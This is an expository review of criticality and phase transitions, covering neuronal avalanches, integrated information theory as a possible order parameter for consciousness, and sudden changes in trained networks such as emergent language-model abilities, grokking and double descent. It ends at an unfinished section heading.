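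The cutoff matters because critical and noncritical systems differ mainly in their largest, rarest avalanches. In a branching process with a ratio of 0.9, well short of critical, the distribution of avalanche sizes S is S^(−3/2) multiplied by e^(−0.0054S). At a size of 20, the exponential factor lowers the probability by only 10 percent, which is hard to notice in a recording. At a size of 1,000, it makes avalanches about 200 times rarer. If you fit only the small avalanches, you will see a convincing power law in a system that doesn't have one. Every experiment needs some cutoff because electrodes and recording time are limited, but the 2019 study used cutoffs as low as 15 to 25 time bins.

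Mariani, Nicoletti and colleagues (2022) point out in *Disentangling the critical signatures of neural activity* that the exponent relation follows from two assumptions, that avalanche durations follow a power law and that every avalanche of duration T has a size close to T^γ. Sizes then follow a power law with exponent τ = 1 + (α − 1)/γ, which is the exponent relation rearranged. Systems at a critical point satisfy both assumptions, but other systems can too.

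Mariani and colleagues built one such system from units that share a fluctuating source of noise but don't interact. It produced power-law avalanches that roughly obeyed the relation. But in the cortex of four rats, they found that the distance over which activity was correlated grew in step with the portion of the electrode array they analyzed. Their model had no correlations until they let the units interact. *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches* reports that the size of the largest avalanches changes with the size of the system, and that drugs that disturb communication between neurons quickly destroy the power law. These findings are better evidence for criticality than the exponents are. They show that interactions matter, but not that the interactions have exactly the critical strength.

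### Which critical point?

*Modeling neuronal avalanches and long-range temporal correlations* raises the question of what the phase transition is if the brain is critical. It might be between silence and lasting activity (as in a branching process), between scattered and synchronized firing, or between stable and chaotic activity. Measured critical exponents ought to settle this, since systems in the same universality class have the same exponents.

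| System | τ | α | γ predicted from τ and α | γ measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical branching process (theory) | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rat cortex, Mariani and colleagues | 1.75 | 2.1 | 1.47 | 1.46 |
| Units that don't interact, Mariani and colleagues | 1.60 | 1.77 | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Cortex of an awake monkey, Varley and colleagues | 2.74 | 4.23 | 1.89 | 1.33 |

The exponents from the non-interacting units come much closer to satisfying the exponent relation than those from the awake monkey. Neural exponents also vary far more than those of fluids and magnets. Some of this variation may come from recording only a few of the neurons involved, which can shift some exponents well away from their true values (Conte and de Candia, 2025, *Inferring global exponents in subsampled neural systems*). But *Neuronal avalanche dynamics indicates different universality classes in neuronal cultures*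 suggests that even networks grown in dishes don't all belong to one universality class. Until researchers know the cortex's class, they can't predict which exponents it should have at a critical point, so almost any set of values can look like evidence of criticality.

### Distance to criticality in bits

Fontenele later helped develop a method that doesn't rely on avalanches. In *Defining and measuring proximity to criticality based on univariate time series*, Sooter, Fontenele and colleagues (2026) add up the spikes from all recorded neurons in each 40-millisecond interval to get a single series of numbers. They fit a model in which each number is a weighted sum of recent ones plus noise. Then they apply the renormalization group to time instead of space, discarding the fastest fluctuations and rescaling the rest. Most models end up as white noise, a series whose values are uncorrelated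 over time, and the models that don't are critical.

In the simplest case, each value is φ times the previous one plus noise. A rough way to renormalize is to keep every second value, which turns φ into φ². If φ is 0.99, it becomes 0.98, then 0.96, then 0.92, and after ten rounds it is practically zero. If φ is exactly 1, it stays at 1, so 1 is the critical value, even though a series with φ = 0.99 looks much the same over short periods.

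The distance to criticality is the rate at which the data would provide evidence for the fitted model over the nearest critical model. Sooter and colleagues measure it in bits per unit of time, where each bit doubles the odds in favor of the fitted model. In the simple case, gaining one bit would take about 27 steps if φ were 0.9 and about 280 steps if φ were 0.99.

They applied the method to the primary visual cortex of eight rats, each recorded for 96 to 240 hours, and to 13 recordings from mice lasting about six hours each. In both species, the cortex was closest to criticality when the animals were awake and furthest from it in non-REM sleep, with REM sleep in between. Distance from criticality alone predicted which state an animal was in with 94 percent accuracy in mice and 74 percent in rats. Some earlier studies had found sleep closer to criticality than waking, and others had found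 little difference.

This answers part of Destexhe and Touboul's objection. The method uses the whole series, so nobody has to choose an avalanche cutoff. Sooter and colleagues checked it on simulated systems whose true distance from the critical point they knew, including a network of 1,000 spiking neurons. The method also compares the same patch of cortex in different states, which is more informative than calling a single recording critical.

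The rest of the objection still stands. If neurons don't interact at all but share a slowly drifting input, their total spike count will drift with it, and the method will place them close to criticality because the counts stay correlated over long periods. An awake animal moves around and looks at things, so its visual cortex may well receive more of this kind of input than it does during sleep. The measured distance from criticality also tracked muscle activity within each state, as one would expect if movement or general alertness affected it.

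The method has other limits. It can't test for spatial patterns, because it reduces the activity to a single number at each moment. It also tends to overestimate the distance from the critical point when activity is very bursty. This is a concern for non-REM sleep, when cortical neurons often alternate between firing together and falling silent, although the fitted models did reproduce the observed avalanches well. The old puzzle about exponents also remains. In awake mice, the size exponent was 1.50, as in 2003, but the duration exponent was 1.56 instead of 2.

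### Propofol, ketamine and seizures

In *Criticality supports cross-frequency cortical-thalamic information transfer during conscious states*, Toker, Müller and colleagues (2024) studied a different critical point, the edge of chaos. If two copies of a chaotic system start almost identical, the difference between them grows exponentially. In a periodic system, small differences don't grow. At the edge between the two, the growth rate is zero.

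Nobody can restart a brain from almost the same state to measure how fast the two runs diverge, so Toker and colleagues calculated that rate in a computer model and used a statistical test for chaos on real recordings. They found that slow waves in the waking brain were slightly on the chaotic side of the boundary between periodic and chaotic activity. Propofol made the waves more chaotic, clearly in nine rats but less certainly in ten people. Seizures made them periodic in seven rats with a form of epilepsy. The psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT moved them a little closer to the boundary in five mice.

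They also measured how much information slow waves in the cortex passed to fast waves in the thalamus, and the reverse. Both flows fell under propofol and during seizures. The psychedelic increased only the flow from cortex to thalamus. In the computer model, the flow peaked close to the edge of chaos, which may explain why unconsciousness would lie on both sides of it.

Ketamine allows a sharper comparison with propofol because people who seem unconscious on ketamine often report vivid, dreamlike experiences afterward. Varley and colleagues analyzed recordings from 128 electrodes on the brain of one macaque. When the macaque was awake, its avalanches followed a power law up to an average size of about 379 signals. The limit was 347 under ketamine and 48 under propofol. A separate measure of complexity fell by 35 percent under ketamine and 91 percent under propofol.

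The first of these comparisons is less reliable than it looks. There were only two ketamine sessions, and in the published table one of them has exactly the same exponents and power-law limits as the waking recording from the same session, which suggests a copying error. In the other, the power law held only up to 60, not far from the propofol values of 40 and 56. The complexity figures don't have this problem, but complexity isn't the same as criticality. Propofol also gave the best agreement with the exponent relation and waking the worst, so by that test the brain under propofol would be the most critical of the three.

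Researchers disagree about which side of the critical point an unconscious brain is on. *A scoping review for building a criticality-based conceptual framework of altered states* (Gervais, Boucher and colleagues, 2023) examined 49 studies, 18 of them on anesthesia. Most could show only that the brain had moved away from criticality, not in which direction. The tentative consensus was that non-REM sleep is subcritical and seizures are supercritical. Toker and colleagues put seizures on the periodic side, while the title of *Microscale Neuronal Activity Collectively Drives Chaotic and Inflexible Dynamics at the Macroscale* describes seizure dynamics as chaotic.

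Part of the disagreement is about words. "Subcritical" usually means that avalanches die out quickly, and "chaotic" means that small differences grow, so a brain under propofol could be both. But then there is no single distance to criticality. If losing consciousness can count as a departure in either direction from any of several critical points, the hypothesis becomes very hard to refute. For a fair test, researchers would have to specify the transition and the direction beforehand.

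### Phase or boundary?

Most familiar properties of matter belong to a phase and persist across a range of temperatures. Ice, for example, is hard at both −5°C and −50°C. If consciousness depends on criticality, it is more like the milky look of a fluid at its critical point, which disappears if the temperature is slightly too high or too low.

Consciousness would then have to correlate with a quantity that peaks at the critical point, such as the response to a weak disturbance, rather than with the order parameter, which keeps growing beyond that point.

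Making a network bigger also wouldn't be enough to bring it to the critical point. Growth raises the branching ratio only if each neuron gains connections, and continued growth would then push the ratio past its critical value of 1. A larger network may need finer tuning, since the critical region of a magnet narrows as spins are added.

A brain might tune itself to the critical point, for example by weakening connections after large avalanches and strengthening them after small ones, which would keep bringing the branching ratio back to 1. Hengen and Shew (2025), in *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?*, propose that development, learning and the brain's other forms of self-regulation all converge on criticality. *Critical role for resource constraints in neural models* accepts that the brain is near criticality but says that how it stays there isn't clear. The tuning may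 not have to be exact. Algom, Nachshoni and colleagues (2026), in *From structure to experience*, note that the brain's uneven structure could stretch the critical point into a Griffiths phase, a range of settings with nearly critical behavior.

The hysteresis seen under anesthesia suggests two phases with a jump between them, which seems to conflict with a continuous transition. Both accounts could be right if they describe different transitions, or if the brain is like water, whose line of boiling points ends at a critical point.

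### Is experience the same thing as critical activity?

Algom and colleagues propose more than a correlation between criticality and consciousness. Their weak hypothesis is that being closer to criticality makes experience more likely or more intense, and their strong one is that criticality is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. They combine this with Spinoza's seventeenth-century view that mind and body are one thing understood in two ways. On their account, near-critical brain activity is experience itself, described physically, rather than its cause.

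They match the variety of activity patterns a brain can produce with the richness of experience, the brain's sensitivity to its own earlier states with self-awareness, and its similarity across scales with a grasp of the general order of nature. The first match has some intuitive appeal, since a brain with few possible states could hardly have many different experiences. The third is much more of a stretch, because things that understand nothing, such as cauliflowers, can also look similar at several scales.

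Critical systems without experience are the main problem for the strong hypothesis. Water and magnets both have critical points, and we have no reason to think either is conscious there. Varley and colleagues make the same point with cultured neurons and conclude that criticality alone clearly isn't sufficient. Algom and colleagues avoid these cases by limiting their claim to biological systems whose consciousness researchers can assess independently. That limit is sensible for an experiment, but it abandons the general claim that criticality is sufficient for consciousness. Much of the explanation would then depend on whatever makes a brain capable of experience when a fluid isn't, and Algom and colleagues agree that the underlying material matters.

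Algom and colleagues define consciousness as any mental aspect of any bodily activity, and they follow Spinoza in allowing that even a stone has a mental side, though a very poor one. Most things are nowhere near a critical point, so criticality can't be necessary for consciousness in their sense. At most it could determine how rich or self-aware a mind is.

Saying the two are identical also doesn't derive one from the other. Algom and colleagues reply that we need a derivation only if we start by treating mind and body as separate. But nothing in the physics of critical points implies the identity, so Chalmers's objection to other such identities applies here.

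The weak hypothesis doesn't depend on Spinoza, and experiments could count against it. It would be less plausible if people reported vivid experiences from a state further from criticality than one from which they reported none. Researchers could look for such a case by repeatedly waking volunteers from the same stage of sleep, asking whether they had been dreaming, and comparing the distance to criticality in the minute before each answer.

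## Integrated information as an order parameter for consciousness

A theory of consciousness as a phase transition needs an order parameter, and the best-known candidate is Φ (phi), the central quantity of integrated information theory. In *Integrated information theory* (2015), the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi starts from properties that he takes every experience to have and infers what a physical system must be like to account for them. For instance, you see a red ball as one thing, rather than experiencing its color and shape separately. So the system that has the experience should also be a single whole, meaning that cutting it into parts would change what it does. Φ measures how big that change is.

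### Cutting a pair of units in two

Suppose two units, A and B, are each either +1 or −1, and each copies the other's value at every step. If both are +1 now, both will be +1 next. Cutting the connection from B to A means replacing the signal along it with a coin toss. B will still be +1, but A is now equally likely to be +1 or −1. Half the time, one unit will differ from what it would have been, so the damage is 1/2. Cutting the connection from A to B does the same damage, and cutting both does twice as much. Only the least damaging cut counts, so this pair scores 1/2.

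If instead A copies itself and B copies A, nothing travels from B to A. Cutting in that direction changes nothing, so the pair scores zero even though A completely controls B. A system scores above zero only if signals can travel from every part to every other part.

With noise added, each unit behaves like a spin at temperature T, coupled to the other with strength J. When B is +1, A's next value averages tanh(J/T), and cutting the connection reduces that average to zero. The score is therefore ½ tanh(J/T), which is 0.48 when T is half of J, 0.38 when they are equal, and 0.05 when T is ten times J. It falls smoothly as T rises, with no threshold.

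The full calculation also measures how much can be inferred about the past from the present state, and researchers have to repeat it for every subset of the units. Lowercase φ usually stands for the score of one subset, and Φ for a total built from all of them. Each extra unit multiplies the computing time by more than fifty, so researchers can calculate Φ exactly for about a dozen units at most.

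### Five spins

Popiel, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2020), in *The Emergence of Integrated Information, Complexity, and ‘Consciousness’ at Criticality*, calculated Φ for 159 Ising networks. Each had five spins, all connected to one another with random positive strengths. At each of 200 temperatures, they let every network settle for 500 steps and then tracked Φ for another 2,000.

Averaged over the networks, Φ fell as temperature rose, much as the magnetization did. The size of Φ's fluctuations over time, which Popiel and colleagues call its susceptibility, peaked at a temperature of 1.8, as did the magnetic susceptibility. They conclude that Φ is an order parameter with a phase transition at the critical temperature, and suggest that consciousness may arise from a tendency of the brain to organize itself toward criticality.

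Five spins have only 32 arrangements, though, so these networks can have a smooth crossover but not a true phase transition. A peak in the susceptibility isn't evidence of a transition, because the susceptibility of two spins also peaks, and two spins have no phases. The size of their magnetization is 1 when they agree and 0 when they don't, and the susceptibility, which is the variance of that size divided by the temperature T, is greatest at about T = 1.3J.

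Popiel and colleagues anticipate the objection and simulate networks of up to 250 spins, which also have susceptibility peaks. But they measured only magnetization in these larger networks, so the simulations don't show whether the change in Φ sharpens with size. An earlier version of the analysis found that only six of the 159 networks had their highest Φ at the critical temperature.

### An infinite network

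Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), in *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit*, avoid the problem of computing integrated information by making all units identical. Each of the N spins interacts with every other spin at the same strength, J/N. They fix the temperature at 1 and vary J, so the critical point is at J = 1.

The least damaging cut in this network isolates a single spin and replaces its output with noise. For a very large network, that has the same effect as weakening J by one part in N. Each spin's average then changes by an amount proportional to 1/N, but there are N spins, so the total damage stays finite:

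φ = ½ J (dm/dJ),

where m is the magnetization. It obeys m = tanh(Jm), the mean-field equation again, so we can work out both quantities.

| Coupling J | Magnetization m | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0001 | 0.017 | 43 |
| 1.01 | 0.17 | 4.3 |
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.10 |

Unlike the magnetization, φ isn't an order parameter. It behaves like a susceptibility, growing without limit as J approaches 1 from above and nearly vanishing once the spins are firmly aligned. *The signatures of conscious access* reports a similar pattern in its model of activity spreading through the brain's wiring, where Φ peaks close to the threshold for self-sustained activity. If Φ measures consciousness, these results suggest that consciousness occurs at the boundary between two phases rather than within one, as some supporters of the critical-brain hypothesis think.

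But Aguilera (2019) went on to show, in *Scaling Behaviour and Critical Phase Transitions in Integrated Information Theory*, that the result depends heavily on how φ is defined. In the version of the theory current at the time, noise enters only at the first step. When Aguilera followed its effects over longer and longer times in a network of 256 spins, φ shrank, and it was zero at the critical point. The growth in the table appears only when fresh noise is injected at every step.

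The same version of the theory assumes that all past states are equally likely when calculating what the present reveals about the past. Under that assumption, φ stays high far into the ordered phase, which may be why Φ looked so much like magnetization in the five-spin networks. When Aguilera measured damage with a standard alternative, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, he found a peak near the critical point that shrinks as the network grows.

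The φ of part of a network also depends on how the rest behaves. Suppose we calculate φ for three quarters of the network. If the remaining quarter behaves normally, φ still grows without limit at J = 1. If it emits random noise, the critical point moves to J = 4/3, because only the other three quarters contribute to the alignment. If it is frozen, φ has only a modest peak.

Aguilera argues for the options for defining φ that make the known phase transition visible. This is a reasonable way to design a measure of collective behavior, but it makes the growth of φ at the critical point poor evidence that consciousness peaks there, since a definition that missed the peak would have counted as faulty.

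Small networks can mislead in another way. Aguilera coupled one group of spins, the "agent," to another, the "environment." At one coupling strength, the agent alone had higher integrated information than the combined system with 8 or 16 spins, but the combined system had more with 64 or 128. According to the theory, the system with the most integrated information is the conscious one, so extrapolating from a tiny model might identify the wrong system as conscious in a large one.

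### A state of matter, a level of reality and a record of measurements

The physicist Max Tegmark proposed in *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (2014) that conscious matter differs from other matter in the way that liquids differ from gases. His measure of integrated information, Φ, is simpler than Tononi's. It is the number of bits of information that two parts of a system share at the same moment, when the system is divided in the way that makes this number smallest.

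He works it out for a flat Ising magnet of 50 by 50 spins. At very high temperature the spins are independent and Φ is zero. Near absolute zero they all point the same way, so one half reveals whether the other half is up or down, which is 1 bit. In between, the spins form patches, and each patch that straddles the cut contributes about a bit. The maximum therefore grows with the length of the cut. (For a three-dimensional magnet of n spins the paper gives a maximum proportional to n^(1/3), but the same argument seems to give n^(2/3), the number of spins along a flat cut.)

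By that calculation, a warm magnet with 10^22 spins could reach hundreds of trillions of bits. A Hopfield network with 10^11 units, roughly as many as a brain has neurons, can store about 1.4 × 10^10 random patterns. If it is always recalling one of them, its two halves share at most about 34 bits. Tegmark called such small figures for memory networks an integration paradox, because a moment of experience seems to contain far more information. He treats integration as only one of several requirements for conscious matter, which is sensible given that a magnet could score so much higher than a memory network.

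In *Consciousness Viewed in the Framework of Brain Phase Space Dynamics, Criticality* (2011), the biomedical engineer Gerhard Werner suggests that subjectivity is a level of reality that emerges through a series of phase transitions in the brain, body and environment. He places these transitions along the path that a system follows under the renormalization group, with full consciousness at the fixed point. He doesn't offer a quantity, such as integrated information, to measure consciousness.

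This seems to confuse a method of description with a physical event. When a physicist averages over blocks of spins, the magnet doesn't change, and each round of averaging describes the same magnet in less detail. Werner also hopes that finding the universality class of personhood would reveal whether other materials have a form of consciousness, but a fluid can share a magnet's universality class without being magnetic.

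A more recent proposal draws on quantum physics. The parts of a quantum system tend to become entangled when left alone, so describing each part separately is not enough to describe the whole. Measurements undo this entanglement. The entanglement between a region and its surroundings grows with the region's volume when the rate of measurement is below a critical value, and only with the size of the region's boundary when the rate is above it. An observer who measures often enough can also work out the system's initial state.

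Gorsky (2025), in *Consciousness via MIPT?*, conjectures that a similar transition happens as a newborn becomes an adult. In this model, the brain is the observer, recalling an experience counts as a measurement, and the observed system is a mental space in which experiences gather into concepts. The order parameter is the Shannon entropy of the measurement record, which is roughly how unpredictable the results are. Gorsky says the idea uses only the probabilities and not quantum mechanics itself, so it doesn't require the brain to be a quantum system.

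At least this proposal specifies a control parameter and an order parameter. But Gorsky doesn't explain how to obtain a record of recollections from a person, and doesn't calculate the critical rate for a brain. More seriously, the process begins with a collection of raw subjective experiences, so it might explain how a child's experiences become organized, but not why the child has experiences at all.

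### The grid of idle gates

Φ is defined precisely enough to allow specific objections. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a plain grid of logic gates, each connected to its neighbors, can have an arbitrarily high Φ if the grid is large enough, even when the gates are doing nothing. The theory assigns Φ to physical hardware regardless of the program it runs, so an idle chip with this layout could in principle have a higher Φ than a person.

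Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, defend the theory by denying that a high Φ simply means more consciousness. In their view, the idle grid would have an unchanging experience of empty space, with no sense of time passing. They propose describing consciousness by several quantities, including how much the experience varies and how complex its structure is, and the grid would score low on both.

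That makes the grid less absurd, though they admit it remains counterintuitive. It also gives up the feature that made Φ attractive as an order parameter. Barrett and colleagues say it isn't clear which aspect of experience Φ captures, so Φ can't play the role for consciousness that magnetization plays for a magnet.

An order parameter should also be zero in one of the phases. But Barrett and colleagues explain that, under integrated information theory, all of space is filled with patches of matter that each have some experience, mostly of a minimal kind. Experience therefore doesn't vanish when someone falls into dreamless sleep. Presumably, one large patch breaks into many small ones. A better order parameter might be the share of the brain that belongs to the largest patch, similar to the share of nodes in the giant cluster of a random network, but measuring it would require finding the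 patches first.

Nobody can yet calculate integrated information (Φ) for a brain. The formulas need the probability of each possible next state given only the present state, but a brain's future, as scientists normally describe it, also depends on its past. The formulas also require searching every way of dividing the system into units and its activity into time steps. Barrett and colleagues conclude that Φ is not well defined for brains and that nobody has computed it for any real physical system.

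Researchers who report Φ from brain recordings are using proxies for it. Barrett and colleagues compare this to judging a country's standard of living by its gross domestic product, which is informative but has no known margin of error. When researchers tested several proxies on simple models, the same change often raised some and lowered others.

Supporters of integrated information theory have started trying to fix its problems. Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, derives some of the theory's quantities from a principle of statistical physics, by comparing what a system does with the least biased set of histories that fits the known constraints. Kearney writes that recent versions of the theory also distinguish fundamental causal events, which have no memory, from the physical processes we observe, which may have memory. Kearney doubts that this will persuade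 skeptics, and accepts that the various versions of Φ are inconsistent and that problems with large systems remain.

Even if Φ were well defined, only a postulate would connect it to experience. Barrett and colleagues see merit in starting from experience and working back to physics, since working from physics to experience has made so little progress. But the argument works only if each step is compelling, and nobody has proved that only one formula fits Tononi's starting points. Φ follows from a system's parts and their connections, so it is weakly emergent. The claim that Φ is experience, or measures it, would have to be a further law of the kind Chalmers has in mind.

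### Checking the measure without asking anyone

The theory's main practical success is a proxy for integrated information called the perturbational complexity index. Researchers send a magnetic pulse through the scalp and record the brain's electrical response. In people who are awake, the response spreads widely and varies from place to place. In deep sleep and under most anesthetics, it stays local and varies little. The index turns this difference into a number, and doctors have used it to assess brain-injured patients who can't communicate. Barrett and colleagues call these results encouraging but point out that they fit weaker versions of the theory, and arguably rival theories, equally well.

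Researchers trust the index because they calibrated it on people who could say, at the time or later, whether they had been conscious. Delayed reports are especially useful because they can show that an unresponsive person was conscious. For instance, the index stays high in people who are unresponsive under ketamine, which fits the dreams they describe afterward.

Some experiments infer what people see without asking them. When each eye is shown a different picture, people usually see one picture at a time, and reflexive eye movements can reveal which. But scientists learned to interpret those movements by comparing them with what people said they saw. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* explicitly restricts its account to reportable states in human subjects.

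Researchers can find an order parameter for a transition in the brain and test it with finite-size scaling without relying on subjects' reports of their experience. But neither step can establish that the transition is the onset of experience.

Early thermometers may offer some encouragement. People first trusted them because they roughly agreed with the feel of hot and cold, and later used them where touch was impossible. That worked because heat has many other effects, such as melting wax and expanding metal, so people could check different instruments against one another far beyond the range of touch. If several brain measures agreed in adults, they might similarly justify conclusions about infants or other mammals, whose brains are built like ours. Conclusions about a grid of logic gates would be much harder to justify, because we don't know of any effect experience would have there that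 a second instrument could detect.

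## Sharp changes in trained neural networks

Many claims that networks gain new abilities just by growing are about language models, the networks behind chatbots. A language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that set the strengths of its connections, and researchers measure a model's size by its number of parameters. Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, so many researchers began to describe them in terms of phase transitions.

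### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues borrowed Anderson's language of "more is different" and called an ability emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci report in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) that Wei and colleagues' catalogue has 137 entries. Three-digit addition is a typical example. Krakauer and colleagues report that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

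In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo traced many of the jumps to how answers were scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each token right with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 increases the score from about 0.11 to 0.60. Steady improvement on each token can therefore look like a sudden jump, which would disappear if the score counted correct tokens instead.

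The jump in score is sharper for longer answers. To take the score from 10 to 90 percent, p has to rise from 0.79 to 0.99 for ten-token answers, but only from 0.977 to 0.999 for hundred-token answers. A magnet's transition similarly sharpens as the number of spins increases, although nothing abrupt happens inside the network.

A logarithmic axis can also make a gradual rise look abrupt. The last step in the addition example, for instance, is a thirteenfold increase in size.

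This critique has not ended the dispute. Berti and colleagues conclude that smoother scoring removes some jumps but not all. When researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, the results can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. The average over many runs may then rise gradually with model size, even though each run shows either nearly all of the ability or almost none. Hopfield networks near their storage limit split in a similar way. Berti and colleagues also report that a flat average before a jump can hide changes on individual questions. As models grow, they get worse and then better at some questions but better and then worse at others, and the two trends can cancel out.

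Two groups of results would fit both a rounded first-order transition and a simple bifurcation. Finite-size scaling could distinguish between them, but it needs a control parameter other than size. In Wei's charts, model size is itself the control parameter, and the amount of data and computing often changes with it. A proper test would vary something else, such as the amount of data, in models of several fixed sizes.

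### When is a surprise emergent?

Krakauer and colleagues think the argument about jumps misses the point. In their view, an ability is emergent only if the network has reorganized itself so that a few internal variables predict its behavior, as bulk quantities do for a fluid. They list five signs to look for, not all of which need be present:

- a new organization that appears as components are added
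- a rapid change at some value of a control parameter
- compressed internal representations that the network actually uses
- a small internal "alphabet" from which it builds many patterns
- success at tasks unlike those it trained on

A jump in test scores doesn't by itself show emergence. For example, an unfinished computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds the last loop, and then work perfectly, but nobody would call the result emergent. Krakauer and colleagues suspect that training sometimes programs a language model in much the same way.

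They also distinguish "knowledge-out" systems from "knowledge-in" systems. In a knowledge-out system, such as a crystal, complicated behavior comes from simple, nearly identical parts. In a knowledge-in system, such as a trained network, much of the complexity comes from the data, and training adjusts every connection separately. Knowledge-in systems can still have emergent properties, and their examples include memory of the kind that Hopfield modeled. But a test score can't show whether a network has found a compact rule or absorbed many special cases, so researchers have to look inside the network.

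One such attempt used a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which nobody had shown it. This looks like a good candidate for emergence, but a later study described the representation as many separate rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the network uses the representation to choose moves.

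Their standard is demanding but sensible, and it separates emergence from abruptness. Berti and colleagues adopt it and note that researchers have not yet applied it to most of the 137 abilities. The standard doesn't settle whether training involves phase transitions. The best evidence on that question comes from networks simple enough to analyze mathematically.

### Grokking

In 2022 Power and colleagues trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025), the networks learned the training examples almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. Then, after much more training on the same examples, they suddenly got the new ones right. Power and colleagues called this grokking.

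Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel derived grokking as a first-order transition in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023). In Hong and Hong's account, the theory gives the network an effective energy with two low points, one where the network has memorized the examples and one where it has found the rule. The order parameter measures how closely the network's internal units align with the rule. The control parameter is the strength of regularization, a penalty that training places on large parameters. As the penalty changes, the rule-following state becomes more favorable and the order parameter jumps. Rubin and colleagues also found hysteresis and mixed phases. Their derivation uses mean-field approximations, which work best for networks with very many units.

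Hong and Hong also list training time among the things that can cause the switch, but time isn't a control parameter in the usual sense. The network may stay stuck in the memorizing state during the long wait before grokking, even though the generalizing state is already more favorable, much as very clean water can stay liquid below 0°C.

### Two models that can be solved

Adding parameters to a model can make it worse and then better at predicting new data. The error often peaks where the model first has enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, then falls. This pattern, called double descent, occurs even in linear regression, so Krakauer and colleagues don't accept it as evidence of emergence. In *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, Li and Goldenfeld (2026) show that it can still be a phase transition.

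Their network has a single layer with d parameters and learns from N examples whose answers contain random noise of variance D. The control parameter is α = d/N, the number of parameters per example, and the limit takes d and N to infinity together. With no regularization and α below 1, the error on new data after long training is

D/(1 − α).

With D = 1, the error is 2 at α = 0.5, 10 at α = 0.9 and 100 at α = 0.99. When α is above 1, the network fits all its training examples and the error comes back down. If the signal is as strong as the noise and the parameters start at zero, the error is about 11 at α = 1.1 and 2.5 at α = 2.

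The natural order parameter is the network's lasting memory of its starting parameters. It is zero when α is below 1 and equals (α − 1)/α when α is above 1. Li and Goldenfeld compare this memory to the rigidity of a superconductor because the two obey equations of the same form. The memory takes these values because N examples can fix only N combinations of the network's d parameters. When d is larger than N, training never changes the other d − N combinations, which are a fraction (α − 1)/α of the total.

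Near the threshold, training time grows as 1/(1 − α)², so a network ten times closer to it takes a hundred times longer to settle. When Li and Goldenfeld rescaled the errors and training times of simulated networks with 10,000 examples, the results for different values of α fell on the single curve they had calculated. Charts of language-model abilities do not show such a precise match with theory.

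The second descent doesn't guarantee good predictions. When signal and noise are equally strong, always guessing zero gives an error of 2, and by Li and Goldenfeld's formula, the network with more parameters than examples never does better. It can do better only if the signal is stronger than the noise.

Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, analyze linear networks with several layers, in which each layer only multiplies and adds. In the smallest example, three units in a row each multiply their input by σ, so the chain multiplies it by σ³. Suppose the correct answer is to multiply by 1, and regularization adds a penalty of β times the square of each weight. Apart from a constant, the quantity that training tries to minimize is

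σ⁶ − 2σ³ + 3βσ².

When β is large, this is lowest at σ = 0, and the network ignores its input. As β falls past about 0.397, the lowest point jumps to σ = 0.79, where the network multiplies its input by 0.5. But σ = 0 remains a local minimum for any positive β, so a network that starts there can stay stuck. In a chain of two weights, σ instead grows smoothly from zero, as √(1 − β), once β drops below 1.

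Larger linear networks go through a series of such transitions as the penalty weakens, and they learn another pattern in the data at each one, starting with the strongest. The order parameters are the network's singular values, which measure the strength of each pattern in the network. The transitions are continuous in networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) and first-order in networks with more.

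| | Order parameter | Control parameter | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking in two-layer networks | Alignment of internal units with the rule | Strength of regularization | Very many units |
| Double descent in linear regression | Lasting memory of the starting parameters | Parameters per example | Infinitely many parameters and examples |
| Deep linear networks | Strength of each learned pattern | Strength of regularization | Unlimited data and no noise, at any width |

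The last row is an odd case because even a chain with two or three weights has a perfectly sharp change, so the sharpness doesn't come from a large number of units. Ladewig and colleagues call such changes zero-temperature phase transitions, but by the stricter definition they are bifurcations, like the switch in the simplest equation for anesthesia.

In all three cases, researchers derived the change from the network's parts, its data and its training rule, so it is weakly emergent. It is less clear how far the results extend to chatbots. Li and Goldenfeld expect similar transitions in other networks but know of no demonstration that different networks share critical exponents at the double-descent threshold. Huang and Deng leave open whether deep learning has this kind of universality.

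### Does training break a symmetry?

Swapping two internal units in the same layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the network's output. Before training, the units have random connections and are statistically alike. During training they may specialize, and chance determines which unit takes on which role, just as it determines whether a cooling magnet points up or down.

Huang and Deng say that sharp changes in some models resemble symmetry breaking, but they caution against treating this as a general law. The right order parameter and whether a sharp transition exists both depend on the model. Swapping units after training also leaves the network's output unchanged, and the units may still be statistically interchangeable as a population.

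Experiments suggest that much of the difference between two separately trained networks lies in which unit does what. If you gradually change the parameters of one into those of the other, the error usually rises steeply along the way. Huang and Deng describe work in which researchers first relabeled the units so that similar ones matched, and this rise almost disappeared. That supports the comparison with magnets pointing in different directions, but it doesn't show that the networks reached those states through a sharp transition.

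### A small transformer at one size

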